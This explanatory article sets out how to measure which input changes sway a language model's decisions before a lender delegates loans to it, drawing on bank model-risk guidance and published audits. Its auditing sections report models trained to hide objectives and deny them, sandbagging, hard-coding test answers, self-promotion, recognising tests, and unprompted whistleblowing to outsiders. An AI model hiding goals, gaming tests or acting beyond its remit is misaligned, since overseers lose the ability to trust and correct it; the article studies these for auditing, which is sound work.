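# Sensitivity profiles: measuring what moves an AI model's decisions before delegating them

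## What a sensitivity profile is, and why measure one before delegating

A sensitivity profile is a table that shows, for one type of decision, which changes to the input alter an AI model's decision and by how much. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which are trained on text, take a written input (the prompt) and produce a written output. The proposal is for an organisation to measure this profile before it lets a model decide cases without a person approving each one.

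The idea of a sensitivity profile draws on three existing practices. In global sensitivity analysis, statisticians and engineers apportion the variation in a model's output among its inputs. In stress testing, they push the inputs to extremes. In behavioural auditing, auditors probe a system through its responses alone. "Sensitivity profile" is not an established term for language models, and no single paper founded the idea.

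### What a profile looks like

Suppose a lender wants a language model to decide on consumer loans of up to $3,000. The prompt contains the lender's instructions, the applicant's details and a closing question with two options, approve or decline. Before going live, the lender takes 500 past applications, runs each one through the model, changes one thing and runs it again. The results might look like this, though all the numbers are invented.

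| Factor | Ruling before the test | Change | Flip rate (95% interval) | Average effect on approval, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Relevant | $2,400 to $1,800 | 31% (27 to 35) | −29 (−33 to −25) |
| Order of the options | Irrelevant | "Decline" first instead of "approve" | 9% (7 to 12) | −6 (−9 to −4) |
| First name | Irrelevant | Anna to Amina | 3% (2 to 5) | −1 (−2 to +1) |
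| None (same prompt again) | n/a | None | 2% (1 to 4) | 0 (−1 to +1) |

The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the decision changed. The average effect is the change in the probability of approval, in percentage points. The two differ because opposite shifts cancel in an average. In the row for option order, 45 of the 500 pairs flipped, 38 from approval to refusal and 7 the other way. The flip rate is therefore 9%, but the net loss is 31 approvals, or about 6 points. If 23 had flipped one way and 22 the other, the average effect would have been close to zero, and a lender looking only at that number would have missed the problem.

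The bottom row gives the noise floor, which is how often the decision changes when nothing of substance has changed. With a noise floor of 2%, a flip rate of 3% for the first name is not evidence of an effect, but it doesn't prove fairness either, because the interval still includes a loss of two points. Income affected the decisions a great deal, as the lender would want, and a flip rate of only 3% in that row would have been alarming.

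A decision type is a class of decisions with the same question, the same options and the same kind of input. Approving small consumer loans is one decision type; setting their interest rate is another and needs its own profile. The setup is everything around the case: the model version, the instructions, the settings, the tools and the answer format. If the lender moves to a newer model or rewords its instructions, the old table no longer describes the system in use.

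A factor is anything the tester varies, either in the case (income, a name) or in the setup (the order of the options). A factor is relevant if it ought to change the decision, and irrelevant if not. Measurement can't settle which factors are relevant, so the people responsible for the decision have to make that judgment. They should do so before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to justify whatever the test found. Some of these judgments are hard. For example, time at the current address may help predict loan repayment, but it also counts against recent immigrants.

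Many commercial models have closed weights, meaning that a customer can query the model but cannot inspect its parameters, the numbers fixed in training that determine its output. A profile requires only inputs and outputs, so a lender can measure one for a model it can only query.

### How a prompt becomes a decision

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In the simplest case, where the model answers at once and only two answers are in play, the probability of approval is

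P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the score of "approve" minus the score of "decline", and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the higher score. With d = 0.85 and T = 1, the probability is 70%, so three runs in ten end in a refusal of the same applicant. Halving the temperature raises the probability to 85%. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the top-scoring token. That removes the draw but not all of the variation, because services process many requests together and tiny differences in rounding can tip a near tie. Models that write out their reasoning before answering leave more room for runs to diverge, since an early word can steer everything after it.

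The same formula explains why irrelevant factors affect decisions most in borderline cases. Suppose that listing "decline" first lowers d by 0.5, with T = 1. An applicant at d = 0.25 drops from a 56% chance of approval to 44%, while an applicant at d = 4.5 drops only from 98.9% to 98.2%. A profile measured only on easy cases will therefore make almost any model look insensitive to irrelevant factors.

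### Advice, delegation and accuracy

An organisation delegates a decision to a model when the model's output takes effect without anyone approving that case, for example by triggering a payment or a refusal letter. If a person reads the output and then decides, the model is giving advice.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a similar division on 4 November 2026 in a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's current term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), gives the definitions. "Human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person actively monitors the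 system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Only in the first arrangement is the system's output advice. Someone who watches several thousand loans on a dashboard has delegated the decisions, and in practice an officer who approves two hundred recommendations an hour has too.

An accuracy score, the share of decisions that match the right answer, doesn't show what moves those decisions. Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets the 800 clear ones right. Half of the 200 borderline applicants deserve a loan, but for all 200 the model picks whichever option is listed first. It approves them all if "approve" comes first and declines them all if "decline" does. Either way, 100 of those decisions are right and overall accuracy is 90%, even though the order of the options determined the result for all 200 people.

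A model that declines every applicant has a flip rate of zero for every irrelevant factor, yet it is useless as a lender. The income row of its profile would show that income doesn't change its decisions either, but an organisation still needs the accuracy score alongside the profile.

### The case for measuring first

Delegation removes the person who might have noticed that something was wrong. A loan officer who reads each recommendation catches some of the odd ones, and the corrections leave a record. US supervisors have treated such records as evidence. Under the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US deposit insurer, adopted from its fellow agencies, banks were to analyse overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse a model's output. A high rate of overrides was often a sign that the model needed revision.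 Once nobody reviews individual cases, there are no overrides to analyse. But human review is better at catching absurd decisions than arbitrary ones, so delegation removes less protection than it seems to. An officer sees each application once, in one wording, and cannot tell whether a different order of options would have changed the answer.

The stronger reason to measure a model's sensitivities before delegating is that it repeats the same quirk in every file. A loan officer's quirk affects only that officer's files, and the quirks of a hundred officers partly offset each other. If option order lowers the approval rate by 6 percentage points, as in the invented example, a lender that uses the model for 20,000 applications a year would approve about 1,200 fewer. Other lenders that use the same model may see the same effect.

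People can also exploit some influences. If a certain sentence in the box for "purpose of loan" raises the chance of approval, brokers who discover it will put it into every application, however rare it was in past data. Language models seem easy to push in this way. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh found that the models they tested were much more susceptible than people to nudges such as default options and highlighted information. None of the prompting strategies they tried removed the sensitivity. They concluded that "behavioral tests are needed before deploying models" to act for users in complex environments. This is close to making a sensitivity profile a precondition for delegating, although they call for behavioural tests in general rather than a table of any particular form.

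The measurement is also unusually easy to make in advance. A lender can run the same file through a model a thousand times, with one line changed, before it receives any real applications. It cannot test a loan officer this way, because the officer's second judgement of the same file would not be independent of the first.

A sceptic could accept most of this and still think the profile is unnecessary. The sceptic might argue that the lender cares whether borrowers repay, and that any influence large enough to matter will produce bad decisions. Accuracy tests on past cases will catch many of them, and monitoring will catch the rest. Every profile also has gaps, because one could vary endlessly many things. And nobody demands a sensitivity profile of human loan officers.

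The strength of this objection depends on how well the organisation can detect its own mistakes, and lenders detect theirs poorly. A default can take months or years to arrive. A wrongful refusal never comes to light by itself, because nobody can observe whether a loan that was never made would have been repaid. The FDIC text also warns that users are less likely to challenge a model's result when it works to their advantage, and that they may wrongly assume the risk is low because outcomes look favourable to the institution. Monitoring also can't show whether another wording would have changed a decision, because the live record contains only one version of each case.

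The lender could also keep its setup constant, for example by always listing "approve" first. This is easy to do, and it prevents the order of the options from causing two applicants to be treated differently. But decisions on borderline applicants would still depend on an arbitrary choice of layout, and the remedy would last only until someone edited the template or the provider updated the model. It also wouldn't address factors that applicants control, such as how they phrase their request.

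The sceptic seems to be right about some decisions. When a model routes customer emails to departments, mistakes surface within the day, do little harm and are easy to undo, and hardly anyone gains by gaming the system. Accuracy tests and monitoring are probably enough there. Requiring a sensitivity profile before delegation makes sense when errors are slow to appear, hard to reverse or worth exploiting. The OCC (2026) grades its controls on similar lines, by the potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight rather than by technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The case for requiring a profile still rests on this kind of reasoning and on experiments, not on a track record of organisations that measured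 first and fared better.

### The precedent in bank supervision

Banks have faced a version of this demand since April 2011, when the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The FDIC adopted it in 2017 with technical changes.

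SR 11-7 covered models for tasks such as underwriting credit, valuing positions and measuring risk. Testing during development was to cover a range of input values, including extremes that would show the limits of the model's effectiveness, and scenarios outside ordinary expectations. The validation passage, as the FDIC adopted it, called for sensitivity analysis where it suited the model. Banks were to check that small changes in inputs and parameter values moved the output only within an expected range, since an unexpectedly large movement could indicate an unstable model. The agencies also recommended varying several inputs at once, because this can reveal interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

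Under the guidance, management was to have a clear plan for using the results. If testing suggested that a model was unstable, the bank should consider modifying it, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach. Banks were to repeat the analysis periodically after launch. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to withhold the model from use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. This applied to vendor models as well as those built in-house. A bank that could not validate a model before use was to document that fact, tell users and senior management, and add other controls to compensate.

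Together, these passages come close to the precondition proposed for language models, but they do not apply directly to text. A small change is easy to define when the input is a number, such as an interest rate that rises by a tenth of a point, but not when it is a page of prose. Swapping the order of two options changes no information, while inserting "not" can reverse the case. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to how much the decision should change, so someone has to judge whether each factor is relevant.

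On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance does not mention sensitivity analysis and drops the instruction to evaluate extreme input values. The closest it comes is to say that testing "may include" trials on data and periods outside the development sample, comparison of alternative assumptions and methods, and critical assessment of data and inputs. Validation still "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", except in circumstances such as urgent business need. The agencies also kept the comparison of outputs with real outcomes and the monitoring after launch.

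SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI (models that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions towards a goal) as "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote refers banks to their own governance practices for anything the guidance does not cover. The guidance therefore applies to a conventional credit-scoring model but not to a language model that does the same job.

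The American Bankers Association, an industry group, welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, was more mixed. It argued that SR 11-7 suited deterministic statistical models, but that applying it rigidly to language models had been slowing thoughtful deployment. It therefore held that the OCC was right to remove SR 11-7, but that removing it without a replacement was dangerous. The piece also cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, that SR 11-7 had legally been a rule despite its label as guidance. Examiners may therefore keep asking the questions they asked under SR 11-7.

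In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The OCC's November examiner framework covers these systems and lists credit decisions among their uses, but Morrison Foerster reads it as creating no new expectations for banks. A bank "may" assess each use before deployment and after material changes, some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", and the range and rigour of testing may depend on how material the use is. Beyond its existing legal obligations, which are unchanged, a US bank that wants to delegate small-loan decisions to a language model has to decide for itself whether to measure the model's sensitivities first, and which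 ones.

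## Deciding what to vary: listed factors, stress tests and open-ended audits

A tester could vary any word of a prompt, so testing starts with a finite list of factors. The lender can write most of that list from its credit policy and published experiments. Testers then use stress tests and open-ended audits to look for influences missing from the list.

### Listing the factors

Before listing factors, the lender fixes one decision type and one setup, and saves an exact record of both. This is the baseline, and each test changes one thing in it or in the case. Groups of applicants need separate profiles if different factors apply to them. For instance, self-employed people have no payslips, and a dip in one month's income is weaker evidence about them than about a salaried clerk.

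A sensitivity profile from one kind of decision is a poor guide to another. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* draws this lesson from hiring experiments, and suggests that hiring tools may need different audits from those used in credit risk. The experiments found modest disparities, often of a few percentage points, which held when the researchers reworded the prompts, removed the interview transcripts or changed the district from a diverse one to a predominantly White one. These checks suggest that the hiring results don't depend much on wording or context, but a lender would have to repeat them on its own prompt.

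The factors fall into seven groups. The table gives an example of each, with the ruling and expected effect a lender might record before the test. The figures are again invented.

| Group | Example of a change | Ruling | Expected effect on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | Monthly income from $2,400 to $1,800 | Relevant | Down by 15 to 40 points |
| Personal attributes | First name from Anna to Amina | Irrelevant | None (tolerance 2 points) |
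| Source and prestige cues | Employer's letter from a famous firm or an unknown one | Relevant within limits | At most 5 points lower for the unknown firm |
| Wording and negation | "Approve only if income is proven" or "Do not approve unless income is proven" | Irrelevant | None (tolerance 2 points) |
| Order and format | "Decline" listed first | Irrelevant | None (tolerance 2 points) |
| Instructions and user preferences | A broker's note hoping for approval | Irrelevant | None (tolerance 2 points) |
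| Surrounding context | The previous file in the session was a fraud | Irrelevant | None (tolerance 2 points) |

One group can contain both relevant and irrelevant factors. For example, a lender's instruction to be stricter should lower the approval rate, but a broker's hopes should not affect it.

To fill the groups, the lender can go through the prompt line by line and ask what would happen if each line changed, including lines that are the same for everyone. It can also draw on old complaints and on overrides from when staff still approved each loan. Loan officers and brokers will know which phrases applicants use to improve their chances.

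The lender records the direction of each factor's effect because a relevant factor can work backwards, as when a higher income lowers the chance of approval. It records the size because a relevant factor can also have too much or too little influence, so it needs an expected range, as banks did under SR 11-7. It could estimate this range by asking several underwriters to decide 50 past files, half of them with the income altered, and measuring how much their decisions change. The expected effect of an irrelevant factor is zero, but no test can confirm exactly zero, so the lender sets a tolerance. Decisions on borderline files change more than decisions on clear ones, so each range must specify the set of files it applies to.

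### Ruling on relevance

The law settles whether some factors may count. A US lender may not count an applicant's race against them, regardless of any correlation between race and repayment in the data. The difficult factors carry some legitimate information but may influence the model more than that information justifies.

Suppose an insurer wants a model to decide whether to cover an operation based on a study cited in the file. Whether the study comes from Harvard or a community college is weak evidence of its reliability. If Harvard's studies hold up more often, a reader who knows nothing else has a reason to trust them slightly more. But much of the reason for that trust, such as a larger sample or a better control group, is visible in the study itself, so the name should add very little once the file describes the methods.

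The insurer can therefore test the institution's name in two kinds of file. It might allow a shift of 5 points between the two institutions when the file gives only the study's conclusion, but only 1 point when the file describes the methods in full. A model that shifts by 5 points in both cases is still giving weight to prestige even when the file contains the facts that prestige stood in for.

"95% of patients survive" and "5% of patients die" state the same fact if the figures are exact and cover the same period, but a reader can still learn something from the writer's choice of words. Suppose that surgeons who favour the operation use the survival wording 80% of the time, and surgeons who doubt it use that wording 40% of the time. If the two groups are equally common, the survival wording raises the probability that the writer favours the operation from 50% to 67%, which is 0.8 / (0.8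 + 0.4). The mortality wording lowers it to 25%. A modest shift in the decision would then be reasonable.

To rule this out, the insurer can add a sentence to the prompt saying that software picked the wording at random. If the decision still shifts with the wording, a sensible inference about the surgeon no longer explains it. Either the wording itself is moving the decision or the model is ignoring the added sentence, and the insurer would want to know in either case. In live use, the insurer can give both figures in every file.

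The people who answer for the decision should make these rulings. At the lender, a sensible panel would include the head of credit, an experienced underwriter, a compliance lawyer with a veto on legal points, and someone who can speak for applicants, perhaps from a debt-advice charity. The engineers who run the test should explain what each change does to the prompt, but they shouldn't make the rulings, because a convenient ruling could make their system look better. The model's vendor has the same conflict of interest.

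The panel will sometimes disagree, and time at the current address is a likely example because of its effect on recent immigrants. The underwriter might accept an effect of up to 10 points and the lawyer no more than 2. They can record both positions and measure the factor anyway. If the effect turns out to be 1 point, the disagreement doesn't matter in practice. If it is 6 points, the head of credit has to decide and give reasons, and the record should include the dissent. A lender that can't settle the matter before launch could leave the field out of the prompt, although the model may infer the same information from other fields, such as a short employment history. The lender could also have a person decide every file in which the field changes the outcome.

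### Negation as a gap in the list

A careful list of factors can still miss negation. Most testers would include wording and try a few paraphrases, but they might phrase nearly all of them positively. Elkins and Chun (2026) argue in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* that a model could pass tests of paraphrase, format and order and still mishandle the word "not", because such tests rarely compare a sentence with its negation. They audited models for this problem in that paper and a companion, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026).

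Both audits use the same 14 moral dilemmas, two each from medicine, finance, law, war, business, education and science. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford an operation that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked at a store that would be easy to rob. The model reads the dilemma and a proposal worded in one of four ways, then answers "agree" or "disagree". Elkins and Chun repeated each combination 30 times, at a temperature of 0.7 where they could set it.

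To compare the wordings, they coded each answer as 1 if it supported the action and 0 if it opposed it. For example, an answer counts as 1 if it agrees that the man should rob the store or disagrees that he should not. They then computed the share of 1s for each wording and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. The result is an index from 0 (the same stance under every wording) to 1 (complete reversal). The table applies this coding to three imaginary models.

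| Proposal | Consistent supporter | Consistent opponent | Model that always answers "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | Agree (1) | Disagree (0) | Disagree (0) |
| He should not rob the store | Disagree (1) | Agree (0) | Disagree (1) |
| He should save his daughter even if he must rob | Agree (1) | Disagree (0) | Disagree (0) |
| He should not save his daughter if he must rob | Disagree (1) | Agree (0) | Disagree (1) |
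| Index | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun queried 26 models and got 39,975 usable answers. They dropped three models that too often failed to answer in the required format, leaving 23 (eight US commercial, seven Chinese commercial and eight small open-source). The average index was 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.63. The open-source models averaged 0.81 and both commercial groups averaged 0.36, but individual models ranged from 0.00 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 1.00 for the open-source OLMo 3 7B. Grok 4.1 scored 0.48 without its reasoning mode and 0.23 with it, so the reasoning setting belongs in the description of the setup.

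*When Prohibitions Become Permissions* covers 16 models and about 27,000 decisions. It reports the average support for the action under each wording.

| Wording | US commercial | Chinese commercial | Small open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 25% | 37% | 24% |
| Should not do it | 34% | 21% | 77% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it requires the action | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it requires the action | 57% | 44% | 100% |

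The two audits share authors, dilemmas and wordings, and nearly every model in the smaller audit has the same score in the larger one, so the two are best treated as one body of evidence. The gaps were about twice as large in the financial dilemmas as in the medical ones.

Elkins and Chun interpret the open-source results mainly as a failure to process "not", but their figures fit equally well with a habit of disagreeing with any proposal about a painful dilemma. Undoing the conversion shows that the small open-source models answered "disagree" 76% of the time to the first wording, 77% to the second, 69% to the third and 100% to the fourth. A model with either problem would produce something like this, because it would give the same answer to a sentence and its negation.

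A question with an obvious answer could separate the two explanations. Suppose someone has collapsed in the street. A model that overlooks "not" would agree both that a bystander should call an ambulance and that the bystander should not. A model that tends to disagree would reject both statements. The audits contain no such control because Elkins and Chun deliberately chose dilemmas without obvious answers.

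That choice also weakens the claim that the wordings are equivalent. In one dilemma, a poor parent with pacifist values can take a well-paid job in weapons manufacturing. Someone who thinks taking the job is permissible but not required could consistently reject both "should take it" and "should not take it", but the index would count this as a complete reversal. Elkins and Chun concede a related point, that "should not" presupposes someone has considered the action, which could prompt different reasoning.

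The index is also biased upward. It takes the largest gap among four rates, each from only 30 runs, so a perfectly consistent model that supports an action half the time would still score about 0.19 on average. The interpretation also departs from the measure in places. After the conversion, the correct result is no movement, but *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* describes the Chinese models' fall from 37% to 21% as movement in the correct direction. That 16-point gap is larger than the US models' 9-point gap.

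Despite its title, that paper tests whether models agree with statements about what other people should do, not whether they obey a prohibition in their own instructions, which is what a lender needs to know. The lender can measure that by writing the same rule as "Decline if there is no proof of income" and "Do not approve without proof of income". If the model can only approve or decline, both versions require the same decision for anyone who lacks proof. The test files should also include applicants with proof, since a model that declines everyone would otherwise appear to obey perfectly. The audits are a good reason to include negation in the list of factors to vary, but a weaker guide to how much it will affect loan decisions or newer models.

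### Stress testing

The rows of an ordinary profile describe changes that happen every week, such as a somewhat lower income or a different name. In a stress test, the lender searches for the conditions under which the model's decisions fail, including the worst case, by trying extreme values, rare combinations of facts, and missing or contradictory fields.

Suppose a lender is choosing what range of incomes to test, and nine in ten past applicants earned between $1,400 and $5,200 a month. The ordinary profile should stay within that range. The stress test should extend at least to the lowest and highest incomes on file, and further if the lender expects a recession or a new kind of customer. The lender should also run separate tests just above and below any limit in its credit policy, such as $1,499 and $1,501 for a minimum income of $1,500. It should test realistic entry errors too, such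 as a yearly salary typed in the monthly box, which makes an applicant appear to earn twelve times as much as they do. If software already blocks an impossible value, such as a negative income, the lender only needs to confirm that the block works.

Rare combinations are harder to choose because even ten fields with three values each allow 59,049 combinations, far more than anyone will examine by hand. Underwriters can narrow the search by naming facts that pull in opposite directions, such as a high income and a recent bankruptcy. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which describes an update to an automated auditing tool, similarly recommends that testers begin writing scenarios by brainstorming broadly, including edge cases and unusual situations, and drawing on real incidents and talks with colleagues. Testers then remove ideas that are redundant or unclear about what they measure, try the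 rest on a few models and read the transcripts.

The panel should say in advance what the right outcome is in each stress case. Sometimes it is neither "approve" nor "decline". For example, if the form gives a monthly income of $2,400 and the employer's letter gives $1,400, a person should review the file. A model that is only allowed to approve or decline can't refer it, so the setup is at fault, and the lender should add a third option before testing again.

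Stress results need their own part of the profile because they measure how the model behaves in a rare situation, but not how often that situation arises. Suppose one file in a hundred contains contradictory incomes, and in 40% of those files the decision depends on which document comes first. The flip rate across all files is then 0.4%, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. But for a lender with 20,000 applications a year, that is 80 people whose loan depends on the order of the documents. The stress row shows the 40%, and the lender can find out from its own records how often such files occur.

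A search for the worst case can also turn up effects that are only noise. Suppose the lender tries 200 different sentences in the "purpose of loan" box, each on 50 files, and picks the one that changes the most decisions. Even if none of the sentences had any effect, a noise floor of 2% would give a 97% chance that at least one sentence showed four or more flips, an apparent flip rate of at least 8%. The lender should therefore rerun the chosen sentence on several hundred new files and put only the second result in the profile.

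### Behavioural audits with economic games

Behavioural audits infer a system's tendencies from its responses. Some use a fixed set of situations, and others let the auditor choose each question based on the last answer.

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, took their situations from behavioural economics. They tested eight models (two GPT models from OpenAI, four Llama models from Meta and two from Mistral), mainly with the dictator game, in which one player divides a payoff and the other has no say. In the basic version, the model chose between two pairs of payoffs, one for itself and one for the other player, with each payoff set at 0, 200, 400 or 600 points.

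For every game, Leng and Yuan worked out which option each of four motives would favour. Suppose the first option gives both players 400 points, and the second gives the model 600 and the other player 200. Self-interest favours the second, and so does competition, the wish to be ahead. A dislike of inequality favours the first. Concern for the total is neutral, since both options add up to 800. They coded each motive as +1, −1 or 0 and estimated how much weight each carried in the choices:

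choice = b₀ + b₁(self-interest) + b₂(competition) + b₃(equality) + b₄(total welfare)

Next they told the model whether it shared a group with the other player. Sharing a group meant drawing the same colour from an envelope, preferring the same one of two painters, growing up in the same town or graduating from the same school. Extra terms in the equation measured how much a shared group changed the weight of each motive, so group membership is an interaction in the sense used in sensitivity profiles.

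Most of the models did not choose purely out of self-interest, and the more capable ones showed group effects more often. Some shifted by up to 40 percentage points towards the total welfare of both players when they learned they had something in common with the other player, according to *Audits Help Change a Chatbot’s Bad Behavior*, the McCombs School of Business' summary of the published study. Models dividing a work bonus with someone who had contributed equally were more inclined to split it evenly. Leng recommends a new audit whenever the model changes.

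A lender could take a candidate factor from this work. Applicants from Cleveland might do better if the instructions say that the lender is based there. The 40 points would not carry over to lending, because splitting points with a stranger is a different task from assessing credit. The equation also contains only the four motives that the researchers chose in advance, so the method can't reveal any others.

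Leng and Yuan partly addressed this by also coding the models' written reasoning, sentence by sentence. Generous choices were more likely when the reasoning mentioned fairness and less likely when it mentioned competition. A lender can use such text to find factors to test. If a model keeps writing about "stable neighbourhoods", the neighbourhood should go on the list. The text can't show that the neighbourhood changed any decision, so the lender still has to vary it. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) also checks the effect of the games' wording, by running handwritten neutral variations of the prompts on a wide range of recent models.

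### Auditing agents

People can also audit a model without a fixed battery of tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it without telling them the objective. Planting a behaviour gives researchers a known answer to judge an audit against. But expert teams are scarce, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit blind.

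*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, therefore replaces the people with language models that conduct audits on their own. It describes three such agents.

- The investigator explores a model with chat, searches of its training data and tools that inspect its internal workings. It solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts, often because it clung to its first hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigators raised this to 42%.
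- The evaluation agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher has described. In 88% of runs, its test could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
- The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of probing conversations without a specific target. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts that it produced.

The misses were mostly subtle or rare behaviours. VentureBeat lists self-promotion, deliberate underperformance in research, and writing code that passes a test by hard-coding the answers. The results may also overstate the investigator's ability, since Anthropic developed it on the same game it used for the test. The lender couldn't fully copy the investigator without access to the model's training data and internal workings.

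In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates this kind of exploration. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation. An auditor model plays the users and the tools in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. In a pilot with 14 models and 111 instructions, Petri found several cases of whistleblowing, in which a model with access to a fictional company's files tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. Some models did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

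The January 2026 version added 70 scenarios. Models had often recognised the first version as a test, so Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter for implausible messages. Together these changes cut the signs of recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. In the more realistic scenarios, however, the tempting opportunities came later and amid more routine material. Some models overlooked them, so the audit did not capture the behaviour it was designed to test.

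Petri explores a model's behaviour but doesn't measure how common a behaviour is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that takes one specified behaviour, generates many scenarios around it and reports the share in which the behaviour clearly appears. The tool distinguished models with a planted quirk from ordinary ones for nine out of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as much. Bloom's results depend on the auditor model, which conducts the conversations. With GPT-5 as the auditor, one planted trait, a steadily rising enthusiasm, produced a gap of about 1 point on a ten-point scale, compared with about 6 with other auditors. An organisation that uses such a tool should record the auditor model along with the result, and preferably try a second one.

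Gupta and colleagues tested several behaviours, including whether models favour an option connected to themselves. A company that wants a model to choose between software suppliers should include such a connection in its list of factors to vary, because the model's developer may be among the bidders.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of auditing agents so far, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of open models, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. Their agent got ten guesses per audit. It named the behaviour about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than half the time with the best tools for generating varied prompts. Those tools need no access to the model's internals, and they did better overall than the tools that do.

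The agent easily found behaviours that appear in nearly every reply, such as flattery, but often missed those that need a trigger. One model gave relentlessly positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never mentioned Anthropic would not see the problem. A lender's model might similarly favour applicants from one employer. A general audit could easily miss this, but listing "employer's name" as a factor and testing a few dozen values might catch it. This is a good reason to keep the list even when agents can search without one.

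### Turning a discovery into a factor

A finding from an audit needs follow-up, because the transcript shows only that a model did something once, not which of the conversation's many features mattered. Anthropic followed up on the whistleblowing cases by removing one element of the scenario at a time and holding the others constant. Three elements had a consistent effect on seven models: how much freedom to act the instructions gave, whether the company's leaders were complicit, and how serious the wrongdoing was. Freedom to act generally mattered most. Without it, GPT-5's average score fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

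The same tool isn't ideal for both jobs. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri by default invents the data, the user's replies and the surrounding software afresh on every run. Two runs of one scenario therefore differ in many ways, which makes comparisons meant to isolate one factor noisy and confounded. For measurement, the lender should go back to its saved setup and fixed files.

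Petri 3.0, the latest version, makes the exploration more like real use. Anthropic released it in May 2026 and gave the project to an independent nonprofit, Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The release integrates Bloom and adds Dish, which according to Meridian Labs runs the audit inside the product's real software, with its real instructions and tools. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested a similar idea on coding audits. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code raised the paper's measure of how well transcripts pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on the tasks didn't change significantly, so the less realistic audits had not been badly misleading in that setting.

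Suppose an auditing agent reports that the lender's model approved several weak applications that mentioned volunteering at a food bank. The lender first reduces this to a single change, such as adding the sentence "I volunteer at a food bank" to the "purpose of loan" box. It also prepares a neutral sentence of about the same length, such as "I take the bus to work", to check whether any extra text has the same effect. The panel then rules on whether volunteering is relevant, ideally before its members learn what the agent found. Finally, the lender runs both versions on fresh files and adds a row to the profile. It should add the row even if the effect disappears, so that the next tester knows someone has checked.

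No audit can show that the list is complete, but the lender can estimate how much its audits miss by planting behaviours, as Anthropic has done, and checking whether the auditors find them. A colleague secretly adds a line to the test model's instructions, for example to favour applicants who mention a pet, and the auditors try to work out what changed. An audit that finds nothing new is fairly reassuring if the auditors catch nine of ten planted influences, but means little if they catch only four. Planted influences are probably easier to find than natural ones, because somebody had to think of them first, so the detection rate for natural influences is likely to be lower.

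## Designing the runs and computing each factor's influence

After settling on the factors, the lender has to choose which combinations of values to run. This choice determines whether the test can reveal interactions between factors and how much it costs, since testing ten factors can take anywhere from 11 prompts to more than 12,000.

### Why testing one factor at a time fails

The simplest plan is to start from a baseline prompt, change one factor, record the output, and restore the baseline before changing the next factor. The results are easy to interpret because any change in the output must come from the factor that was changed. The plan fails when factors interact, as two do in the following invented example.

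Each loan file contains a reference about the applicant's rent. Three factors take the value +1 or −1 with equal chance:

- x₁ is income, high (+1) or low (−1).
- x₂ is the source of the reference, a letting agency (+1) or a private landlord (−1).
- x₃ is the framing, "paid on time in 19 of 20 months" (+1) or "paid late in 1 of 20 months" (−1).

The model's probability of approving the loan is

P = 0.5 + 0.30x₁ + 0.05x₂ + 0.10x₂x₃

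The lender would not know this formula. It would see only the model's answers, which over many runs would approach these rates:

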